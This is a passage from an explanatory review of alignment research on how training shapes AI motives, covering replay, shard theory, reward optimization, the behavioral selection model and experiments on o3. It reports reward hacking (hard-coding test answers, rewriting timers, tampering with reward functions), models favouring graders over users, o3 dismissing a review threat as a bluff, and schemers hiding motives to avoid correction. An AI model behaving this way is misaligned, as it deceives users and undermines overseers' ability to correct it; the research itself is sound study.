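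Baines and colleagues also found that a learned behaviour can weaken when later training leaves it out. They invented a dialect of Python with eight rules, described all eight in midtraining documents, and then fine-tuned models on programs that showed only four. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size tested followed the other four rules less and less.

Reinforcement learning sometimes preserves less of the effect of earlier training than imitation does. In the trading world, Baines and colleagues also used reward in place of examples, again on assignments where both motives gave the same answer. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had read the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models tended to choose the cheapest crew. Finding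 the lowest price is easier than working out which crew seven clauses select, so a model learning by trial and error may have discovered that method first. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### When later training supports it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a more lasting effect. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Two of those three were also trained on chats about harmlessness or about Claude's values. All four versions then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

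Every version improved, and those that started out better aligned remained so. To see how this can happen, suppose two models misbehave in 20% and 5% of cases, and training lowers the log-odds of misbehaviour by 1 in both. The rates fall to about 8% and 2%. Reward that pushes both models in the same direction need not close the gap, although the gap shrinks as both rates approach zero.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results look contradictory, but the experiments differed in several ways.

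| | Model the size of o4-mini | Small Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fictional AIs choosing an aligned or a misaligned action | Accounts of Claude's constitution and of AIs behaving well |
| Related chat training | None | In two of the four versions |
| What later reward favoured | Correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning | Harmless behaviour |
| Tests | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tasks | Ethical dilemmas for agents, questions about the constitution and an automated audit |

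The most important difference is that OpenAI's reinforcement learning neither rewarded nor penalised the installed disposition, while Anthropic's supported it, so both results could hold for the same model. Running both kinds of reinforcement learning on the same starting models would show how much of the disagreement this difference explains.

The choice of training material may also matter. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptation, which lowered its rate of misconduct in similar dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also showed the AI reasoning about its values lowered the rate to about 3%. They also found that the model behaved worse in a scenario that gave the AI a name other than Claude. A model may therefore apply documents about its own named character to itself more readily than fiction about various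 AIs. However, Khursheed and colleagues found that constitutions with and without reasons for their rules held up about equally well once reward opposed them.

Anthropic's researchers say they are not claiming that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Replay

If a disposition fades because training has moved on to other data, developers can keep returning to the old data, a method called replay. The timing matters, as de la Fuente and Conmy found when they retrained Qwen3-32B on the philosophy of impermanence. Imitating example answers from a Claude model damaged Qwen's performance on hard science questions. To repair it, the researchers added 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic questions.

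When they mixed these generic answers with the 9,963 philosophy examples from the start, the model recovered most of its lost performance and misbehaved in only 4% of the fictional scenarios. When they instead trained on similar generic answers after the philosophy examples, performance also recovered, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, about the original model's level. The 41% figure comes from a separate earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the generic data undid the effect of the philosophy examples only when it came after them.

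Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, offer a mathematical model of why memory matters. An agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. It has met a situation n_H times in a setting that always rewarded good conduct, and then meets it n times in one that rewards only the task. If the agent counts all its experience equally, the probability that it breaks the rule is

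(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n)

where α and β describe its initial leaning towards the task and towards good conduct. Take α = β = 1 and n_H = 100. The probability starts at about 1% and reaches one half after 100 exposures to the new setting, so undoing the training takes as long as the training did. The first violation comes much sooner, however, and is more likely than not within 12 exposures. Quadrupling the earlier training would quadruple the time to reversal but only roughly double the time to a first violation. A disposition can therefore remain dominant long after exceptions have begun to appear.

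An agent that forgets is much less protected against later training. If each new experience moves its choice probabilities a tenth of the way towards the rewarded action, it will favour breaking the rule after 7 exposures to a reward for doing so, however long the earlier training lasted. Its good conduct lasts only if it keeps returning to the setting that rewards that conduct. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations with small neural networks, learned conduct survived later task-only training when the networks replayed earlier data, but vanished in some networks without replay. The researchers caution that the same mechanisms may not govern deployed language models.

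### Longer and more varied training

In the studies that report its length, reinforcement learning was short. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers for 120 steps, Baines and colleagues ran 256 steps, and Glass and colleagues ran about 420. A slight pressure can go unnoticed over so few updates. Suppose a habit appears in 20% of answers and slightly reduces reward, so that training at first lowers its log-odds by 0.001 per update, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example. By the same calculation for ordinary policy gradients, the habit would still appear in about 18% of answers after 120 updates, and an experimenter might well report that it had persisted. After 10,000 updates, it would appear in fewer than 2%.

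OpenAI's experiment came closest to commercial practice, since it imitated the company's own training process, but it covered only one fairly small model and one set of documents. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test whether replay or midtraining protects a disposition against reinforcement learning. Most of the installed dispositions concerned safety, which ordinary training data often touches on, so apart from the cheeses, these experiments provide little evidence about harmless quirks.

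The variety of training may matter as much as its length. Developers train the most capable models on many kinds of task at once, and more kinds make it more likely that some will contradict a given habit by accident. In supervised fine-tuning, contradictory examples were enough to reverse a choice when they made up 2% of the data, and 0.1% may have been enough to restore refusals. Nobody has measured what share of contradictory tasks would have the same effect in a long reinforcement learning run.

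## How reward shapes values: shard theory and its critics

Later training can erode a disposition, mask it or leave it unchanged. In a model that plans ahead, whether the disposition persists also depends on the model's own reasoning, which in turn depends on what training has led the model to want. If the coding model wants to amuse the people who read its code, it has a reason to keep joking. If it wants only correct code, a joke is at best harmless. If it wants reward itself, it will leave out jokes wherever it expects a grader to dislike them. As long as jokes don't affect the score, all three models could do equally well in training, so the score doesn't determine which one a developer gets.

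### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a well-trained agent wants reward. The assumption is natural because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over a finished task if it could have only one. The agent need not represent reward explicitly.

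Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot's recent actions more likely in similar situations. The robot was responding to the rubbish and the bin when it acted, so training strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away. Later the robot learns that the button changes its network. It could now press the button itself, but this would make it a robot that presses the button more often, and nothing it has learned to want gives it a reason to do that.

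An early version of the robot might think that putting rubbish away leads to reward, and training might strengthen that thought. Turner replies that one could equally expect the robot to start caring about blue walls if it works in a blue room. This comparison is weaker when training covers many tasks, because the walls change between tasks but reward is always present. Turner accepts that broad training could reinforce thoughts about reward in many situations, though it also reinforces an interest in the tasks themselves.

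Another argument for expecting training to produce reward optimizers is that it selects agents for high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red things as much as agents that seek the goal. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't organise their lives around that aim.

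Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume very thorough exploration. Turner notes that if these proofs applied to people, anyone could end up crossing the world for a drug they had never tried. A model trained with policy gradients likewise learns nothing from actions it never takes. An agent that understands the button may also avoid it deliberately, since pressing it could make the agent stop caring about rubbish.

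Turner's original post said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but in November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients. Policy gradients make certain actions more or less likely in certain situations, and the resulting changes to internal computations depend on the network's existing weights. Turner expects learning to build on concepts the network already uses. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves would easily learn to run from bears too. The prediction about values therefore rests on an assumption about how networks generalise that does not follow from the update formula.

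In September 2023 Turner added that the 2022 post concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which have no separate component for predicting what actions will lead to. GRPO is one of these methods, so the argument still covers much of the training of today's language models. However, the post did not analyse models that learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins.

### Shards

If agents do not generally come to want reward, something else must explain what they do want. Turner and Quintin Pope proposed an answer in September 2022, starting with people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), explains their view that human values consist of shards, which are context-dependent influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built up. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward in someone's brain, the brain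 strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a shard that influences decisions about friends.

A shard is active in situations that resemble those in which it formed. When several are active, each "bids" for some actions and against others. The theory has no formula for combining these bids, but a simple picture is that each shard adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of an action. Suppose the coding model has a humour shard that adds 2 to the log-odds of a joke whenever a person will read the code, and a formality shard that subtracts 3 when a court will read it. If nothing else affects the choice, the model jokes in 88% of birthday programs and 27% of court files. The humour shard is equally strong in both, so someone who saw only the court files would underestimate it.

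Turner and Pope expect most shards to be about things in the agent's picture of the world, such as friends or rubbish, rather than about reward. The order of events matters because early shards influence what the agent does next, and therefore what reward can strengthen.

In a large network, shards might become sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another. *Shard Theory*, a forum overview, suggests that such bargaining could explain why people act against their better judgement and why reflecting on their values changes them. A coding model that cares about both humour and clarity might settle on joking only in test files, where a joke distracts fewer people. Proponents also expect that shards able to plan will gain power over those that cannot, because a shard that responds to expected consequences can steer the agent towards situations that suit it. A shard that only reacts to cues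 has no influence until a cue appears.

### When joking is a value and when it is a reflex

Joking is a reflex if a cue triggers it and the model doesn't consider it when planning. It is a value if the model compares possible outcomes partly by how much joking or amusement they contain. Turner's robot could begin with a reflex, such as grabbing any rubbish in the centre of its view, and later plan how to clean a whole building. The change is gradual, so an agent can be partway through it.

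Suppose jokes raise reward in informal projects. If a file's informal style prompts the model to joke, updates will tend to strengthen the link between that style and jokes, which is a reflex. If the model jokes because it predicts that the reader will smile, updates may instead build a value by giving such predictions more influence over its choices. That influence could extend to error messages, documentation and languages that never came up in training. When jokes don't affect reward, training has no systematic tendency to build either the reflex or the value, though the model may still have picked one up from human writing during pretraining or through incidental reinforcement.

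The two can look the same during training but should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Valuing jokes for their own sake also differs from valuing the amusement they bring, and a model can do either.

| Change | Reflex | Values joking itself | Values amusing readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deletes all comments before anyone reads them | Jokes as before | Has a reason to keep joking | Stops, or jokes where people will see it |
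| The usual cue is missing, but the reader would enjoy a joke | No joke | Has a reason to joke | Has a reason to joke |
| Two equally good plans differ in how much room they leave for jokes | No preference | Prefers more room | Prefers more room if people will read the jokes |
| The model learns that further training will remove its jokes | No reason to object | Has a reason to object | Has a reason to object if readers enjoy the jokes |

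An elaborate enough set of reflexes could imitate a value in familiar cases, so a test should use unfamiliar ones. The last row concerns protecting one's goals, a convergent subgoal that helps preserve values but not reflexes.

### Would wanting reward earn more of it?

In the comments on Turner's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a policy that understands the world well and picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that just tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. In the notation used earlier, Δ is positive whenever the grader's preferences diverge from the task and the policy follows the grader.

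Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, thought this gave too little weight to the fact that agents don't explore everything. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would make an agent want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied that an agent may settle on its goals before it encounters a case where the two differ. If they coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either or both. If it wants task completion and understands its situation, it could then avoid experiences that would change that goal.

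Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, distinguished two cases. Reward and the task might diverge only if the agent seized control of the reward, which it could avoid doing. Or they might diverge slightly in almost every task, which the agent could not avoid. This happens when human raters score the answers, because an agent can nearly always score a little higher by working out what they will like.

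Commercial training often resembles the second case, since learned reward models have flaws that a policy can exploit, but a policy can exploit them without thinking about reward. The model that put "galactic" into nearly every story may have acquired a habit that its reward model happened to score highly. Working out what the grader rewards has a larger advantage when flaws vary from task to task, because one general skill can then replace many narrow habits. This is one consideration behind the behavioral selection model, which predicts a model's motives partly from how well they would have served it in training.

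Christiano's argument also assumes that training finds the reward-seeking policy. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that an agent that receives its reward as an input could become curious about the number and consider trying to increase it. Even if the agent decided against this, a small change to its weights would reverse the decision, and training would push in that direction because the expected reward was higher. Pope replied that a policy gradient can reinforce an action only after the agent has tried it. Matthew Gray countered that if a network already contains some tendency to pursue reward, updates could strengthen that tendency directly. Turner thought the model would learn simpler habits first, and that once these earned the reward, little pressure would remain to develop a more elaborate motive.

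### Agents that plan

The writer Gwern argues that Turner's restriction to model-free algorithms excludes less than it seems to, because such an algorithm can train a policy that does its own modelling and planning. In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes its weights. A recurrent network receives its past rewards as input and can carry information from one choice to the next. After training across many swaps, it changes levers after the old one gives no reward a few times, even though its weights are fixed.

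Such a network could learn when to switch levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the worse one 25%, and that the chance of a swap having just occurred is 1%. Each failure is three times as likely after a swap as without one, so it triples the odds of a swap. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 81 to 99 after four failures and 243 to 99 after five, when switching becomes the better choice. The network has learned to infer where the reward is, although the algorithm that trained it makes no such inference.

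This refutes the idea that a model-free algorithm can produce only fixed habits. It does not clearly show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because getting the payout is the whole task and the two goals never conflict.

The same difficulty affects their dispute over AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead and using a neural network to evaluate positions. Turner argues that much of the program's skill comes from the network's learned evaluations, which might track something that accompanied reward in the past. Gwern replies that with enough search the program's choices would converge on those that maximise the true reward, whatever errors the network makes. In a board game, reward comes from winning, so both accounts predict much the same play.

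In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes reaches a conclusion closer to Turner's for agents with planning built in. In Byrnes's account, the planner relies on a learned estimate of how good each imagined future would be, because it cannot look up that future's reward. A separate learning process adjusts the estimate when actual reward differs from it. The planner therefore pursues whatever the estimate rates highly, which is generally not reward itself.

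Byrnes adds that an agent tends to keep crediting a reward to the first thing that predicted it well. A child who learns that sweets bring a reward comes to want sweets. Years later, the same person may learn that the reward depends on signals in the brain, but doesn't automatically start wanting those signals. Sweets already predict the reward, so there is no prediction error left to learn from.

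The same logic applies to jokes in code. Suppose an agent estimates the reward for a correct program containing a joke as V = w_c + w_j, where w_c is the credit for correctness and w_j the credit for the joke. Each time such a program earns a reward of 1, learning changes both credits by the same fraction of the error, 1 − V. If the agent first learned from programs without jokes, w_c is already 1, so the error is zero and the joke gets no credit. If every correct program contained a joke from the start, and both credits began at zero, each would rise to 0.5. The agent would then partly want the joke, at least until it encountered correct code without jokes or jokes in incorrect code. Which habits become desires can therefore depend on the order in which an agent meets them.

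Wireheading means seeking the reward signal directly. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent prefers more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all people have only the weak drive. Turner's post claims that agents won't try to maximise reward. Byrnes commented that he would have said only that they won't necessarily do so.

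### The algorithm's target and the policy's target

Much of the disagreement comes from asking what "the agent" optimises. Richard Ngo suggested asking instead about the targets of the algorithm and the policy, and also proposed separating claims about training from claims about deployment. The algorithm adjusts weights in ways that tend to raise reward. The policy the weights implement may aim at reward, at something that accompanied reward in training, or at nothing in particular. Ngo expected most reinforcement learning researchers to give sensible answers to questions phrased this way.

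The distinction removes Turner's first target, the argument that agents want reward by definition. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk, who had worked on an earlier paper about the gap between a training objective and a model's own objective, replied that the paper had already made this point. Turner answered that people who accept it in principle often forget it when they reason about particular systems. Which targets policies acquire remains an empirical question. Ngo thinks reward will probably become a strong instrumental value for policies, and sees this as a reason they might also come to want it for its own sake.

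Developers also select among training methods, keeping those that score well across many tasks. Even if today's algorithms don't produce reward optimizers, this search for better algorithms might. But a high score is weak evidence of a policy's motives, whether people are choosing between methods or an algorithm is choosing between weights. The argument that selection produces reward optimizers is stronger for methods that must handle unfamiliar tasks, where a policy benefits from working out what earns reward.

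Christiano also doubted how much we can learn about trained networks from human psychology. Human brains do more than reinforcement learning, and he thought the details of people's fear of death and hopes for their children fit poorly with learning from an inborn reward. If other mechanisms produced these values, the fact that people care about many things besides reward is weak evidence about trained networks.

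Shard theory makes few quantitative predictions. It does not specify how many rewarded jokes turn a reflex into a value, how strongly the resulting shard will influence behaviour in a new context, or how much contrary training would remove it. Turner maintains that the theory can't be used to explain just any behaviour, because a shard must have a plausible history of reinforcement and appear in contexts similar to those where it was reinforced. These requirements allow qualitative tests, but the theory also lacks a detailed account of how competing shards become a coherent agent, which would determine which habits survive reflection.

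### Whether reward hacking refutes Turner

Language models now often cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing in the answers the tests expect. Developers call this reward hacking, and Gwern cites it as evidence that models do optimise reward. Turner disagrees in a follow-up, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*. "Reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the grader. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner holds that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, which the 2022 post was not about.

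Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards changing its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That is evidence against a strong drive to tamper in that model, but Turner acknowledges that a model can optimize for reward without tampering. A model might cheat on a test because it wants reward, and no one can reliably tell whether that is the reason. Even a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

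Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. One earlier argument against it was that agents form other values before they learn what reward is. But language models read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts, so this training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To disprove this, a model would have to choose more reward over a completed task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal, without being trained or instructed to maximise reward.

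Several commenters thought this was the wrong threshold. One described models such as o3 as wanting to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what the grader checks than to what the user intended, and solving it may include tampering with tests. Another argued that for most purposes such a model is as troublesome as a true reward optimizer, since the two differ only when the model can access the reward number itself. Others replied that the difference matters for safety, because a true reward optimizer would make it more urgent to secure the reward mechanism. The distinction can also be unclear, as when a developer asks for faster code and the model rewrites the timer to report zero. This alters a measurement that feeds into the reward, but not the reward function.

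Newer evidence supports the critics on the broader question of whether models take account of their graders. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that as reinforcement learning went on, o3 increasingly sided with what it believed its grader preferred over what users and developers wanted. Their definition of reward-seeking includes models that seek reward only as a means to other goals, so the result doesn't establish that o3 wants reward for its own sake.

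### What shard theory implies for unrewarded behaviour

On this account, a shard doesn't need continued reward to survive. If the coding model acquired its humour in informal projects and then trains only on mathematics, the humour shard may stay inactive, so no reward acts on it directly. The model could then joke again the next time it writes a birthday program.

But the humour could also disappear. Training on mathematics may alter weights that the humour shard uses, or strengthen a formality shard until it overrides humour in every context. If the model reflects on its habits, the shards that plan may agree on behaviour that excludes a mere reflex. Shard theory is compatible with the experiment in which a preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later training while a preference for America often eroded, but it would also have been compatible with the opposite result.

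A reward optimizer wouldn't necessarily stop joking either, because it has no reason to avoid jokes that don't affect its reward. The accounts differ more clearly when jokes lower the reward. Suppose the model finds out, in a setting unlike its training, that the grader has started deducting points for jokes, although the user enjoys them. A reward optimizer would stop at once. A model that values amusing the user would have a reason to continue, and one that jokes by reflex would probably continue until new updates weakened the habit.

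## Whether varied training replaces many drives with one

A model trained on thousands of kinds of task would need many local habits to score well on all of them, whereas a single motive, such as wanting reward, could be enough on its own. If training favours the single motive, that motive might displace the many context-dependent drives that shard theory describes. The model's quirks might then disappear too, but only if the new motive also gives the model a reason to drop them.

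### Motives that cause their own selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare such motives. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside a model that influences what the model does. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the probabilities of many actions in many contexts. Reinforcement learning gives a pattern more influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. We should therefore expect trained models to contain patterns that training selects because of the behaviour they cause.

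A motivation, in their terms, is a pattern that favours whichever actions the model expects to bring about some outcome. The outcome can be as simple as every opening bracket being closed, so a model can have motivations without a long-term plan.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. To judge how strongly training selects for a motivation, they ask how much an agent with that motivation would raise its reward. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests does well, but it could do better by also satisfying erroneous tests and pleasing the reward model. An agent that wants a high number in the log files does equally well if the only way to raise that number is to earn more reward. If it can edit the logs without changing the reward used in training, the edit does not make training select more strongly for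 its motivation.

If a tendency to joke affects neither the test results nor the reward model's score, whether it survives depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything that shapes a model's motives apart from selection on behaviour. These include what the model learned in pretraining and which computations a network represents most easily.

### Three kinds of motive that score equally well

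Mallen and Shlegeris identify three classes of motive that could earn the highest possible reward in their example.

Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes others, such as a model that cares only about the reinforcement of its current action and one that wants developers to deploy it even if it has to give up reward.

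Schemers want something that being selected in training would help them achieve. For example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run has a reason to score well in training, because a high score keeps its motives in place until it has more power.

The remaining class is mixtures of local motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges. One motive might drive the model to pass tests, another to flatter the reward model, and a third to write tidy documentation. Each motive only has to match the reward in its own narrow context, so a mixture can include fixed rules and reflexes as well as goals.

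Suppose a training task contains a faulty test that only a hard-coded answer can pass. A reward-seeker hard-codes the answer for the reward, a schemer does so to protect its long-term plans, and a model with a mixture of drives does so if one of them is to pass every test. All three earn the same reward, and they behave differently only in situations that training did not cover.

| Situation | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Mixture of local motives |
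|---|---|---|---|
| Developers credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour | Accepts | Has a reason to decline, to avoid exposure | Depends on which motives the offer triggers |
| The model could secretly gain lasting power | Takes it if it raises the current reward | Has a reason to take it | Often has no motive that applies |
| A new kind of task arrives with an unfamiliar grader | Works out what the grader rewards | Does the same if it expects the result to matter for selection | Relies on whichever habits the task triggers |
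| A joke would affect nothing the model cares about | No reason to joke or to stop | No reason to joke or to stop | Jokes if a habit of joking is part of the mixture |

Developers could use the first situation as a test, though a model may doubt that the offer is genuine. The test would also miss fitness-seekers that want deployment more than reward, because accepting the offer would put their deployment at risk.

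### What favours one motive and what favours many

The main argument for a general motive is that when the model has no suitable habit for a new task but can work out what would score well, a general motive earns more reward than the existing mixture of drives, so training strengthens it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising every document. A commenter pointed out that language models do memorise some passages word for word, and that larger ones appear to memorise more, so general and piecemeal learning can increase together.

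Simplicity may also help. A single motive that works everywhere could take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of separate ones.

Mixtures of motives have an advantage if training is less varied than it looks. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as unit tests and one reward model, and one motive for each kind would then be enough to reach the highest score. By this reasoning, a thousand programming exercises that all use unit tests add much less pressure towards a general motive than a thousand exercises graded on different criteria.

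Local habits are also fast, because a model that closes brackets out of habit does not have to work out whether the grader would reward it. A commenter objected that speed matters only if slow reasoning loses reward, as it does under a length penalty. The post's author agreed in part, but noted that a network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps for each token it produces, which could favour quick habits even without a penalty.

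Finally, training may stop long before it finds the best-scoring motive. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying certain kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as one important influence on a model's motives and do not expect training always to produce the fittest motive.

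The two possibilities can also combine. A reward-seeker can rely on habits for routine work, as long as it recognises when a habit would lose reward and overrides it. Such a model could keep nearly all of its old habits and only occasionally override one to pursue reward.

A schemer needs some computation that makes it stop pursuing reward when another strategy would serve its long-term goal better. Redwood Research suggests that if this computation never affects behaviour in training, it might atrophy, leaving a fitness-seeker. An unused quirk, such as a habit of joking, might atrophy in the same way. But neither reward nor weight decay does much to remove an unused computation, so atrophy would have to come mostly from updates that reuse the same weights for something else. A counting argument favours schemers instead, because many more long-term goals lead to scheming than there are ways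 to be a fitness-seeker. A commenter replied that such counts prove nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

Developers add a further selection pressure when they change a model's training because they dislike something they found in testing. This can remove quirks that the reward ignores, if someone notices them. It can also remove obvious reward-seekers while leaving models that hide their motives better.

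### How much variety would it take?

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to estimate when reward-seeking should win. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. Its expected reward in one environment, or type of task, is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

Here p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s (the post's "reward-seeking skill") is the average reward of such attempts, and l (its "local skill") is the average reward of all other attempts. The skill gap is s − l.

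The post expresses each of these three quantities as a sigmoid of an underlying number, which means that the number is the quantity's log-odds. Call the three numbers x, y and z, for p, s and l respectively. If training raises R by gradient ascent, then a reconstruction of the dynamics from the post's description in words is

dx/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

dy/dt = a·p·s(1 − s)

dz/dt = b·(1 − p)·l(1 − l)

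The first line is the earlier formula for the push on a single habit, with the skill gap written as Δ. The constants a and b are learnabilities, which determine how fast each skill improves with practice. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so a rare way of thinking gets little practice.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start with a large lead in skill that local learning is too slow to close, or its skill may improve quickly enough to overtake the local skill. Otherwise, the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare.

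Suppose the model starts with p = 0.01, s = 0.8 and l = 0.2, with b = 1. Reasoning about reward quadruples the model's success, but the push on x is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.006. The push on z is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.158, which is 27 times as large. If s stays at 0.8, the local skill catches up after about 13 units of time. Reward-seeking has then lost its advantage, after rising only from 1% to 1.04% of attempts.

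Adding environments can change the outcome if learning in one transfers to others. Suppose there are N similar environments, and the tendency to reason about reward transfers fully between them but local skills don't transfer. The push on x is then N times as large, while the push on z stays the same. The table shows roughly how many environments would let reward-seeking reach half of all attempts before the local skill catches up, again with s fixed at 0.8.

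| Initial share of reward-seeking attempts | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 28 |
| 0.1% | 260 |
| 0.01% | 2,600 |

Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the number of environments needed by about ten. The actual number would be smaller, because the reward-seeking skill would also improve with practice. If the tendency transferred at half strength, about twice as many environments would be needed. The post likewise found that the critical number of environments forms a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. It found a similar relationship in simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skill, learnability and similarity to one another.

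The result assumes that reasoning about reward improves performance on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skill does, neither of which is certain. The toy model also treats the two skills as separate, so learning to sort a list while ignoring the grader doesn't help with sorting one while thinking about the grader. The post calls this unrealistic and proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers can set or measure the skill gap and the amount of transfer.

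Several commenters questioned the comparison. One wanted it to account for the effort of learning each skill. If reward-seeking still requires the local skill in every environment, a model might do better to spend the effort on that skill. For example, a model that knows a grader will check its sorting function still has to know how to write one. But if one general skill could replace many local ones, reward-seeking would take less effort to learn. The same commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking, so varied training might produce a model with broad skills and no particular focus on its grader. Another commenter thought that drives specific to a context might direct a model's attention to the best strategies there, and so speed up learning.

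The amount of transfer also seems to differ between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected, and they suspect this is because Qwen 3 models usually don't carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. In supervised fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised this tendency much more readily. The same variety of tasks could therefore produce a general motive in one family of models and separate habits in another.

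### Path dependence and reflection

The behavioral selection model compares motives as if training consisted of one typical episode, but the order of updates also matters. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that tries a form of cheating early on, gets penalised a few times and stops, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They consider such path dependence somewhat plausible, and accept that their framework would predict little if it were strong. Local habits that develop early could likewise keep a model from practising reward-seeking enough to benefit from it.

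The framework also leaves out what happens when a model thinks about its own motives. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post, expected reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. In May 2026 Mallen agreed that it might be the dominant one. Redwood Research argues that fitness-seeking may not survive reflection, partly because concepts such as reward are hard to apply in situations far from training. A general motive could thus prevail during training and later be replaced.

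### Signs of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) gives a simple example of a conflict between a user and a grader. The prompt specified whether a number should be odd or even, but a tag in the same prompt indicated that the opposite kind would earn reward. The researchers compared versions of o3 from early and late in capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before safety training. The later version followed the tag more often.

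The late version ignored the hint when the tag's name suggested something undesirable, such as a cost or a loss. During training, it became more responsive to related names such as "score" and "grade". It also decoded a hint written in brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

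The finished o3 followed the hint less often, so safety training had either reduced the tendency or masked it. Commenters on the post disagreed about the motive for following the hint. One argued that a schemer would not reveal itself for such a trivial prize, so the model probably wanted reward for its own sake. The researcher who wrote the post replied that the model might have correctly judged that developers would not retrain it over a toy test, and that its reasoning was too convoluted to show which motive it had.

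An explicit hint may also look like a puzzle that the model is supposed to solve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what models believed before the test. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's graders reward one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Neither set of documents described how AI models behave. If the copies then differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the grader influences the model more than the user does.

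The grader's and user's preferences need to conflict because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please the user.

The styles included single or double quotation marks and two equivalent ways of building a list. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

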